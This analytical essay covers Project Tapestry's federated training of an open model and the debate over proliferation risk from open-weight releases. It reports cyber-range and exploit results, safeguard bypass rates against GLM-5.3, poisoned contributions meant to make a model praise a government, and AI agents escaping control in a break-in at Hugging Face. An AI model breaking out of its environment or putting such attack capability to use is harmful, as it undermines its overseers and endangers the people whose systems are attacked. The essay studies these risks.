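The main attempt to train a shared open model across countries is Project Tapestry. The AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it on 8 April 2026 with LeCun as chief science adviser. He writes on the project's main page (AI Alliance, *Project Tapestry*, 2026) that most of the world downloads open models while "almost no one shapes the process".

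### One round of federated training

Tapestry uses federated training, in which the data stay at each site. The AI Alliance credits McMahan and colleagues with formalising the method in 2017. A typical round has four steps.

1. A coordinator sends the same copy of the model to every site.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a set number of steps.
3. Each site sends back its new weights, or only the changes to them.
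4. The coordinator averages the results into a new shared model and sends it out for the next round.

If site k trained on nₖ examples out of a total of n and ended with weights θₖ, the new shared model is

θ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) θₖ

where the sum runs over all the sites. Suppose an Indian site trains on 3 million documents and an Australian site on 1 million. One of the model's billions of weights starts at 0.50. After local training it is 0.62 in India and 0.42 in Australia, so the merged value is

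(3/4 × 0.62) + (1/4 × 0.42) = 0.57

The Australian data lowered this weight, but India's raised it by more, so even a plain average would raise it slightly, to 0.52. Weighting the average by number of documents raises it further because India supplied three times as many.

The choice of formula affects how much influence each country has. Weighting by data favours large countries and languages with a lot of text. A plain average gives Iceland as much influence as India, but a member could then gain more by registering as several sites.

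### Why sites exchange weights rarely

According to Pluralis' *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, each machine in a data centre computes a gradient at every training step, a list of numbers showing how to change every weight to reduce the model's errors. The machines average their gradients before any of them takes the next step. Over the internet, this exchange takes so long that the chips do almost no training.

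A model with 7 billion weights shows why. At two bytes per number, each exchange requires a site to send 7 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes, or 14 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second needs 112 seconds for that and another 112 seconds to receive the merged version. If a training step takes c seconds, an exchange takes x seconds, and the sites exchange after every H steps, the share of time a site spends training is

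U = Hc / (Hc + x)

The table uses c = 10 and x = 224.

| Steps between exchanges | Time spent training | Data each site sends in 100,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4% | 1,400 terabytes |
| 30 | 57% | 47 terabytes |
| 500 | 96% | 2.8 terabytes |

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, relies on such infrequent exchanges. The company Prime Intellect reproduced it and trained a model across three countries while keeping its chips busy 90% to 95% of the time. Project Tapestry (2026) also chose this type of merging in a reference document from May.

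However, the copies drift apart between exchanges because each adjusts to its own data, and the average of two well-trained copies can be worse than either.

Compressing updates also saves bandwidth. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that participants trained over ordinary internet connections, exchanging updates every 30 steps. Their software divides the changes to the weights into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 numbers at the usual 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. An update to a model with 7 billion weights would shrink from 28 gigabytes at that precision to about 190 megabytes. Each participant adds most of what it left out to its next update, so that information is usually delayed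 rather than lost.

### The "N+1" design and the rule against capture

Tapestry's planners call their structure "N+1", meaning one shared base model and any number of adaptations, each belonging to the country, company or institution that makes it. Christopher Nguyễn, the project's chief architect, presented it at a Paris workshop in May, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026). Each participant, or node, trains the base model further on local data and can return the changes for review and possible inclusion in the next base. Each node also does its own fine-tuning, safety work and deployment.

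Participants can choose how widely to share their data. They can publish it, let the consortium train on it without redistributing it, keep it on their own computers and return only weight changes, or use it in a private adaptation that the consortium never sees.

According to its technical website, *Project Tapestry*, the AI Alliance plans to use an existing open-weight model as the first shared base and move to its own model when it has enough data and computing power. Early adaptations could therefore inherit the slant of whichever company made the starting model, as some Japanese adaptations of Qwen apparently did.

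Nguyễn's main principle is "anti-capture". He told the workshop that "you can't participate and then have things yanked from you" because someone has changed their business model. He wants the system's architecture to enforce this, so that participants don't have to rely on contracts or trust. Dean Wampler, who helps lead the architecture work, said the project would record every contribution as a numbered version, give maintainers the right to review it, and be able to undo it later.

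A site's contribution is hard to remove once other sites have trained on top of it. If the site's change Δ entered the average with a share s, the coordinator can subtract sΔ from the current weights, but the other sites' later changes will still reflect Δ. Removing it exactly would mean returning to the version before the merge and repeating everything since. Hector Liu of MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, argued in Paris that developers must be able to trace each saved version of a model to its training data. Such a record would at least show where to restart.

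Under this architecture, a member that leaves keeps its data, its computers and a working copy of the model. It has no such guarantee about the next base model, because someone must decide which contributions to accept and how much weight to give them. On its main page, the project promises training "with no single authority over the run" and also lists "centralized technical integration" among its principles. In a June announcement, the AI Alliance described the base model as "developed centrally".

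Whoever runs the integration will have considerable power. The organisation promises globally trusted governance, but the work group responsible for turning this into rules is still provisional. IBM is prominent in the project. Anthony Annunziata, the alliance's chairman, is a director at IBM, and Wampler also works there. This doesn't show that IBM controls Tapestry, but rules against capture need to cover the project's hosts as well as its members.

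The roadmap leads from small tests to an attempt to match the best models.

| Planned date | Goal |
| --- | --- |
| June 2026 | First commitments from partners, technical demonstrations, a prototype data catalogue |
| September 2026 | A training platform for many nodes, a first legal framework for data, initial governance |
| End of 2026 | A small base model trained from scratch and the first national or institutional adaptations |
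| First half of 2027 | Early use in government and industry, larger training runs |
| Summer 2027 or later | A model at the scale of the leading ones, if the project has enough data, computing power and money |

### What happened in Milestone Zero

The project completed its first technical test, Milestone Zero, on 1 September 2026. The test used four sites, at BharatGen (a publicly funded Indian AI developer), at Monash University in Australia, in Sydney and in Virginia. They ran two proofs of concept, exchanging only model weights. The joint training apparently linked just two of the sites, since the next stage is meant to go "from two nodes to many".

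The researchers first varied how often the sites merged their weights. Halving the number of merges while keeping the total amount of training the same halved the traffic but made the result about a third worse, a large loss for that saving.

Other recent work has found that loose coordination harms performance much less. Decoupled DiLoCo uses separate groups of machines that train at their own pace and send updates to a central synchroniser. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports performance comparable to standard training for several sizes and types of model. The difference may come from the data. Participants in Covenant-72B all drew on one collection of web text, so their copies learned from similar material between merges. The point of Tapestry is for each site to have different data, so its copies will probably drift apart faster. If so, Tapestry would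 do better to compress its updates than to merge less often.

The second result concerned uneven hardware. The Indian site had more chips and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. Suppose one site needs 10 days for its data and another needs 40, and each sends an update after every tenth of its work. The slow site sends updates on days 4 and 8, so the fast site receives only two before it finishes on day 10. The slow site receives all ten of the fast site's updates.

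This is a problem for LeCun's plan, because countries with few chips are often the ones whose languages and cultures existing models cover worst. The fast site could wait, but then its expensive chips would sit idle. Slow sites could send updates after less training, but then the model would learn less from their data. Accepting updates after the main run has finished would let it learn more from that data, but the updates would come from an outdated copy of the model.

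Disconnections caused less trouble. When one site dropped out, the other continued training with the last update it had received, and no site waited beyond a fixed limit. The larger experiments with Decoupled DiLoCo support this, since the system kept its quality while the researchers deliberately caused continuous hardware failures. A member that has an unreliable connection or leaves halfway through therefore need not stop the others from training.

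### Survey answers changed but behaviour did not

Tapestry also has to show that training on a country's texts makes a model suit that country. In June the AI Alliance announced progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture, without giving figures. The September findings were less encouraging, because further pre-training on culturally grounded data changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. The June announcement and the September findings may refer to different experiments.

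In its code repository, Project Tapestry proposed using the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map to measure alignment. The map uses people's survey answers to place their countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. Researchers can ask a model the same questions and see which country it is closest to on the map.

This method can miss what matters to users. A model might answer in a survey that obeying one's parents is very important, then advise a student to take a job abroad against her parents' wishes, and the student would notice only the advice. Buyl and colleagues had already avoided questionnaires in their study of political bias, and the Tapestry result is another reason to test models in ordinary use.

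One plausible explanation is that cultural texts change what a model knows about a society, while how it gives advice comes mostly from later training in desired behaviour. If this is right, a country would need both an archive of its books and people to write and rate answers in its own language. It could use those answers and ratings to train any open-weight model with a suitable licence. Joint pre-training would then matter more for the base model's quality and continued supply than for its cultural fit.

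Closing this gap is one of three tasks for Milestone One, which the project scheduled for September to November 2026. The others are to train across many sites with unequal computing power and to turn draft data rules into a framework that partners can sign. OpenMined, Common Crawl and the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, joined for this stage. As of 30 November, the AI Alliance had announced no Milestone One results in the latest posts on its blog.

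### Private data and bad contributions

The AI Alliance's headline for Milestone Zero was "No training data moved." The files did not move, but a model's weights can carry information about the data it was trained on. A language model may memorise a rare passage, such as a patient's name beside a diagnosis, and repeat it to a later user. Wampler named this as one of the project's critical problems, and the project's security work group plans to study how updates can leak data, along with several defences.

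One defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect a model. Abadi and colleagues showed in 2016 how to apply it to neural networks. At each step the software cuts every example's gradient down to a maximum size and adds random noise to the total. For two data sets D and D′ that differ by one example, the guarantee is

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

where M is the training procedure, S is any set of possible resulting models, and ε and δ are small numbers that the developer chooses. With ε = 0.1, adding one patient's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10%, plus the tiny amount δ. Stronger privacy requires more noise, which does the most damage to what a model learns from small data sets. An archive in a language with few speakers would therefore suffer more than a huge English one.

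Another defence is secure aggregation, which hides each site's update from the coordinator. Suppose two sites want to add the numbers 3 and 5. They secretly agree on the number 100. The first sends 103, the second sends −95, and the coordinator gets the correct total of 8 without learning either contribution. Real systems do this for every weight. With only two sites, each can work out the other's number by subtracting its own from the total, so a small consortium gains little from the method.

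Secure aggregation also conflicts with Tapestry's plan to review and undo individual contributions, because it hides each update from reviewers. Trusted execution, a third technique on the project's list, might help. It uses hardware that hides a program's data from the computer's owner, so software could check an update without revealing it. The reviewers would then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and decide in advance what the software should look for.

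Checking updates matters because a member could send a damaging one by accident or on purpose. A ministry might train its copy to praise the government and return the changes as a cultural contribution. Lidin and colleagues faced a similar problem with Covenant-72B, which anyone with suitable hardware could help train. Their software, Gauntlet, tests whether a participant's update reduces the model's errors on a small sample of text. It also checks whether the update helps more with the text assigned to that participant than with other text. If it helps more with the other text, the participant gets a negative score, because the participant has probably copied someone else's work. Gauntlet also rescales unusually large updates so that no one participant dominates the average.

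Tapestry could copy the rescaling but not the comparison, because its coordinator has no access to each site's training data. It could test updates on public text instead, but the examples Tapestry most wants to include are among the hardest for it to check. An honest update from an archive of Wolof poetry might look useless, while an update that trained the model to praise a government in a single language might pass.

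### How large jointly trained models have become

Covenant-72B was the largest decentralised training run when Lidin and colleagues described it in March 2026. The table compares it with three other decentralised runs, two earlier ones that they tested and one newer one, and with a model that Meta trained in the ordinary way. The computation figures use the common approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, and guessing scores about 25%.

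| Model | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Who could help train it | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with the hardware | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone with the hardware | Not in the comparison |
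| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | Meta only | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 70B using little more than half the computation, though it did worse on some tests, such as one that asks for the likely ending of a story. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models used different data and training recipes. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that training over the internet must produce a poor model. It is weaker evidence that such training is competitive, because Llama 2 came out in 2023 and the best open-weight models now trail proprietary ones by only a few months.

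The hardware requirement also limits who can take part. Each participant in Covenant-72B was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. Pluralis-8B lowered this barrier in July 2026. It was trained for 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and their owners could join and leave at any time. Each machine held only part of the model and passed its intermediate results to the next. According to *Agora* (2026), the run was 63% as efficient as training in a data centre, so it needed about 1.6 times as much computing power for the same work.

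Larger models may suit this arrangement better. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that communication shrinks relative to computation as models grow. In a simplified layer of width d, calculations per token grow with d², but the machine passes on only about d numbers.

The gap between Covenant-72B and the leading models is mostly due to computing power. If one chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips could repeat Covenant-72B's pre-training in about 13 hours. Leading developers' runs are far longer and often use more chips. At the same speed per chip, 10,000 chips running for a month would do about 55 times as much computation as Covenant-72B's pre-training required, and 100,000 chips running for three months would do more than 1,600 times as much.

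These decentralised runs also leave untested Tapestry's distinctive idea that countries can pool what they learn from private and very different data, which is where Milestone Zero ran into difficulty. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B show that strangers can pool their computers, but both were trained on public web text.

### Whether private data would make up for less money

Tapestry's supporters think such data can give the consortium an advantage over richer developers. At the project's June event in New York, they cited an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of public human text. Developers could use it up between 2026 and 2032, according to the estimate. Ronnie Falcon of OpenMined compared this with roughly 180 zettabytes of digitised data of all kinds, most of it outside the public web. Michitaka Tsuda of Japan's Open Data Spaces project had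 argued in Paris that legal or commercial constraints often prevent valuable scientific and industrial records from being moved to a central developer.

For now, Tapestry needs computing power more than it needs text. Covenant-72B used less than 0.4% of the estimated public supply of text. The argument is stronger for languages that are rare online. Kaushik Bhatta of the AI Alliance noted that about 5% of people speak English as a first language, while about half the text collected from the web is English. Some of this imbalance can be reduced without private data. Common Crawl, which collects web pages for public use, ran a pilot with the African research community Masakhane that asked people to suggest web addresses in underrepresented languages. The pilot found more than 28 million new pages.

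Falcon proposed leaving private data out of the weights. When a user asks a question, an assistant would query the data owner's records and receive only the information it needs. OpenMined is building such a system for 70 news organisations in Indonesia. The approach keeps the model from memorising private data, makes it easier to credit sources, and lets data owners withdraw their material later. It would not improve the model in languages it handles badly, and the assistant's owner would still decide which sources to consult.

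Even with better data, someone has to pay for a large model. Annunziata named four obstacles: data, computing power, funding, and people and governance. He argued that the institutions in Paris already held substantial resources but needed a way to combine them. If a training run cost $400 million and 20 members split the bill equally, each would pay $20 million, which many governments could afford. But if the finished model is open to everyone, a government could instead pay nothing, wait for the release and adapt the model at home.

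Tapestry offers contributors a say in governance, recognition, access to improved base models and the right to adapt them. The last two are a reason to contribute only if non-members don't get them anyway. The project could give members earlier access or let only them influence the training, but either choice would leave non-members dependent on a model that others control. *Unextractable Protocol Models* explores a more restrictive arrangement in which many parties train and run a model without assembling its complete weights in one place. That would make it easier to charge for use, but it would remove the protection LeCun wants from open weights, because no country could keep a full copy.

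## Weighing the risk that open release spreads dangerous abilities

LeCun's seventh premise is that releasing foundation models openly is less dangerous than leaving them to a few companies. His critics point to proliferation risk, the risk that open release gives dangerous abilities to people who could not otherwise get them. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun's fellow Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are deeply concerned about the risks of AI. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report 2026, which warns that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than a closed model's and run it unmonitored.

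### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue the critics' case at length in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They use "open-source" loosely, for any model whose weights are free to download, and they accept that open release has so far done far more good than harm for most software and AI. But they recommend that developers not openly release, at least at first, some highly capable models that they expected in the near future, because these might help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They thought the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough to make the most extreme harms possible.

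They argue that a developer loses control of a model by publishing its weights. Copies stay in circulation even if serious harm follows. People with enough skill and computing power can train a model's refusals away or train new dangerous skills into it, so tests of the original model can't reliably predict what altered copies will do. The developer also can't see what people ask a copy on their own computers, so it can't spot an attack in preparation or ban the attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards hardly hindered its own work with recent open-weight models.

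Supporters of openness often reply that publishing code makes ordinary software safer, because many people look for flaws and whoever finds one can help fix it. Seger and colleagues think this advantage is weaker for models. Researching a model's weaknesses takes a lot of time and money, and the fixes are often complicated and incomplete. Users also don't have to install an improved version, and malicious users have good reason not to. Seger and colleagues therefore expect open release to increasingly favour attackers as models become more capable.

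This part of their argument is about flaws in the model itself, while LeCun's claim that defenders benefit is mostly about flaws in other software, which a model can help find and repair. Both can be right, so settling the dispute requires evidence about particular kinds of attack.

### The marginal-risk procedure in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, offer a procedure for collecting that evidence. They argue that showing a model can help with something harmful is not enough, because people may be able to do the same harm without it. What matters is marginal risk, the harm that open release adds:

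marginal risk = risk with the open model − risk in the comparison case

The estimated risk of open release depends on what it is compared with. Suppose criminals commit 100 successful frauds a year with existing tools. They would commit 130 if a new model were available only through its developer's service, since some would get past the safeguards, and 150 if anyone could download the weights. Open release then adds 50 frauds a year compared with existing tools, but only 20 compared with a closed release of the same model. Critics of open models tend to use the comparison with existing tools, while supporters tend to use the comparison with a closed release.

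The procedure has six steps.

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish how society already defends itself.
4. Look for evidence that open models add harm which these defences don't stop.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the added harm, including with the help of open models.
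6. State the assumptions and uncertainties behind the result.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could not show by themselves that open models had raised the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues did not conclude that the studies were wrong. They also worked through two examples of their own, and found in one that open image generators had already caused clear harm by making it easy to produce sexual images of real people without consent, and that good defences looked hard to build. In the other, they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low in early 2024.

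They acknowledge that the procedure does not weigh risks against benefits, so it can't by itself determine whether to release a model, and that it covers only dangers someone has already thought of. It is also poorly suited to irreversible decisions, because a developer that waits for evidence of harm at step 4 may get it only after publishing the weights, when it is too late to act on it.

The table applies the first three steps to the two dangers that LeCun mentions most often.

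| Step | Biology | Cyberattack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | Someone with little laboratory experience tries to make a dangerous virus | A criminal or small group tries to break into computer networks |
| Existing risk | Papers, textbooks and videos already contain much of the information | Attackers already have automated tools, and one working flaw is enough for them |
| Existing defences | The practical work is difficult, and it needs materials and equipment | Layers of protection, rewards for reporting flaws, security updates |

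### Biology: 153 novices in a laboratory

The best evidence for step 4 in biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked without guidance, and with a harmless virus, on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

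AI did not help participants complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before they stopped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model.

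These results fit LeCun's remark that having a recipe is far from making a weapon, but they don't rule out a moderate increase in risk. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so AI may have reduced success, made no difference, or more than doubled it.

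The results differ for work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of tasks relevant to biological security. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to use them fully. Together, the two studies suggest that AI makes up for much of a novice's lack of knowledge but little of their lack of manual skill. People with laboratory training might therefore benefit more than the novices in the trial did, though neither study tested this.

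The trial is also out of date as a guide to open models. Its participants used proprietary models, the newest released in August 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models in the comparison. So a novice today can download a model that is probably more capable than any the trial's participants had.

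The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. New defences (step 5) could include controls at those points, which work whether or not a model's weights are public. On this evidence, open models of the mid-2025 standard added little risk from novices. However, nobody has published a comparable trial of the models people can download now, and even a small increase in the probability of a pandemic would matter because the harm would be so large.

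### Cyberattack: from finding flaws to completing an attack

Kapoor and colleagues' reassuring judgement on software flaws rested on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In early 2024, the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws. The evidence on what models can do has since changed a great deal.

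AISI measures this ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a small company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, reached step 17 and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The most capable American models, all closed, averaged 28.5 steps.

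The two institutes also tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting this, but it never gained full control of the target. The leading closed models gained full control for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

One success in ten attempts is more worrying than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Retrying can also be cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. But the simulated company had no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, defenders would have a chance to notice each failed attempt.

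In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Japan's AI Safety Institute later found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)). Irregular, an AI security firm, had the model attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, though still behind the leading closed ones (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

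The most realistic test involved Firefox, a browser with some 200 million users. Software developers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, which can show attackers where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay to attack each of six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 in computing costs. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments to reach that point, and about the same amount on similar attempts on Chrome, which failed. The model had used an unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Firefox's developer, Mozilla, and Mozilla fixed it.

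These results show what open models can do, but there is much less evidence of added harm, which step 4 requires. About a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that little had visibly changed. He also claimed that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos Preview, the closed Anthropic model that first caused alarm about this ability in April, had leaked. "Black October", a wave of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software, followed weeks later, along with more reported break-ins. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits to being nervous about it. He now expects an expensive period of adjustment rather than a collapse.

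A rise in disclosed flaws does not show who found them or with which model. Defenders using closed models find flaws too, and disclosure often means a fix is coming. The 2024 judgement that open models add little marginal risk no longer holds for what they make possible, but nobody has yet measured how many successful attacks they have added.

### Two readings of a lag of a few months

How much harm open release adds also depends on how soon others could get the same ability. AISI found that the best open-weight models it tested in mid-2026 trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyberattack ability, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic describe both models as strong at building complete attacks without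 human help (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026), but the two are not necessarily equal. Barry writes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Epoch AI based its estimate of the lag on GLM-5.3. If he counts back from that model's release, it matches closed models from before Mythos Preview.

Critics of open release see the lag between closed models and comparable open ones as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before a comparable open model existed. If a hospital network needs nine months to replace its weakest systems, it finishes in time with a ten-month lag, but is exposed for five months with a four-month lag.

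Supporters of open release argue that if everyone will have an ability within months, keeping one model closed achieves little and meanwhile favours the organisations that its developer chooses to help. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai made this case when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that small security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed providers should not control them.

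The two sides are partly answering different questions. Suppose five developers will be ready to publish equally capable models in months 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. If only the first holds back, the public gets the ability one month later, so releasing in month 5 adds one month of risk. If all five hold back, the delay lasts until someone else catches up. The short lag is therefore a good reason to expect little from one company's restraint, but it doesn't count for much against a rule that binds all of them. A rule in a single country would do little, because the most capable open-weight models come from China.

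On 1 December AISI reported that two closed OpenAI models had solved its hardest range in every completed run (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). This range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike it, has no way in planted by its designers. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model could do the same by the middle of 2027. But the lag could also grow, and AISI warns that open models' earlier progress does not predict whether they will match the latest jumps.

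### Testing LeCun's replies

LeCun briefly answered the critics in his UN keynote in June, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). He first argued that people greatly overstate the dangers of bioweapons and cyberattacks, since language models mostly repeat stored knowledge. The laboratory trial gives him some support on biology, but the evidence on cyberattacks is against him. To break into the latest Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 had to combine a recently fixed flaw with one that nobody had published, so it could not have found the second flaw in any published source. LeCun treats programming as a narrow exception to his view of what models can do, but that exception covers the ability that worries governments most.

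According to French Tech Journal, he has also compared the danger to email, which brought spam and scams that people then learned to deal with. Kapoor and colleagues partly agree, since filters against fraudulent messages work whether a person or a machine wrote them. A large email provider can improve its filter once for all its customers, but a flaw in widely used software stays open on every computer whose owner has not installed the update, and many hospitals and small firms are slow to do so.

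LeCun's strongest reply is that defenders gain too. A company can run an open model on its own code without sending that code to anyone, getting a closed developer's approval, or worrying that the developer will withdraw the model. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei disputes that wider access automatically gives defenders the advantage, according to 李 (2026) in *Anthropic 否认支持禁止开源权重 AI，呼吁加强安全测试*.

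Whether he is right depends largely on how fast fixes reach users. Suppose a browser ships an update every seven days, its developers publish fixes evenly through the week, and an attacker needs two days to turn a fix into an attack. The attacker can then use every fix published more than two days before an update, which is five-sevenths of them, or 71%. If the attacker needs only 12 hours, as in the fastest of the Firefox experiments, the share rises to 93%. With daily updates, the slower attacker could use none of the fixes and the faster one could use half. Keeping fixes private until the update is ready would remove this advantage. So defenders can gain from open models, but only if they change how they work, and the organisations least able to do that will suffer most of the harm.

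LeCun told Forlini in an interview this autumn that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents in which AI agents got out of control, including the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He blamed badly designed test environments and called the incidents "totally preventable". This is a fair criticism of the developers, and it partly helps his case, because keeping the weights private did not make these models safe. But if well-funded laboratories can't reliably contain their own agents, open release leaves the same job to thousands of operators with less money and experience, some of whom won't try.

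His comparison with the suppression of printing fails in one respect. Censors object to what people might read, whereas Seger and colleagues object to handing out a tool that carries out attacks, and they would leave most models open. The comparison is still useful as a warning that a restriction can spread beyond its target. The American export order in June responded to worries about hacking, but it removed access to all of Fable 5, including for people who used it to study or translate. A rule aimed at one dangerous ability can cut off much harmless knowledge if nobody can separate the two inside a model.

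### Whether Anthropic lobbies against open source

LeCun's claim that companies like Anthropic lobby to make open source illegal does not match what Anthropic has published. Amodei (2026) writes in *Our position on open-weights models* that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote this in July, a month after LeCun's remark, when some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei opposed such bans as protectionist and said they would not address his main worries.

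Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. He says this danger is the same whether or not the model has open weights. Amodei and LeCun therefore both worry about concentrated power, but Amodei is thinking of foreign governments and LeCun of companies. Amodei's second fear is misuse, and he considers open models riskier in this respect because they are hard to safeguard and monitor, and nobody can take the weights back.

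Anthropic asks for tighter export controls on chips, action against distillation, and mandatory safety testing, all of which would affect open models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*). The first two would make it harder for Chinese developers, the main source of capable open models, to keep up. Masnick (2026) mocks this position in his headline, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, adding that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good".

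The effect of mandatory testing would depend on the standard for passing. Anthropic says the rule should cover both open and closed models. Suppose two developers have equally capable models that could help attack a power grid. If each model is tested as its developer will offer it, the closed one can pass because of its filters and account checks, but the open one can't rely on these because users can remove them. A rule that applies equally to both developers could therefore stop the release of the most capable open models, while leaving the great majority unaffected. LeCun's charge is partly true for that small group. As a claim about open source in general, it is wrong on the published record, and he has offered no evidence of private lobbying that contradicts that record.

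### What each side stands to earn

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute. It sells access to closed models, has never released an open-weight one, and competes with cheap models such as GLM-5.3. Its staff reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. That comparison also helps Anthropic market Claude. Government institutes in three countries have independently found that recent open models have strong cyber abilities or weak safeguards, which supports the general finding, but the exact percentages come from Anthropic alone.

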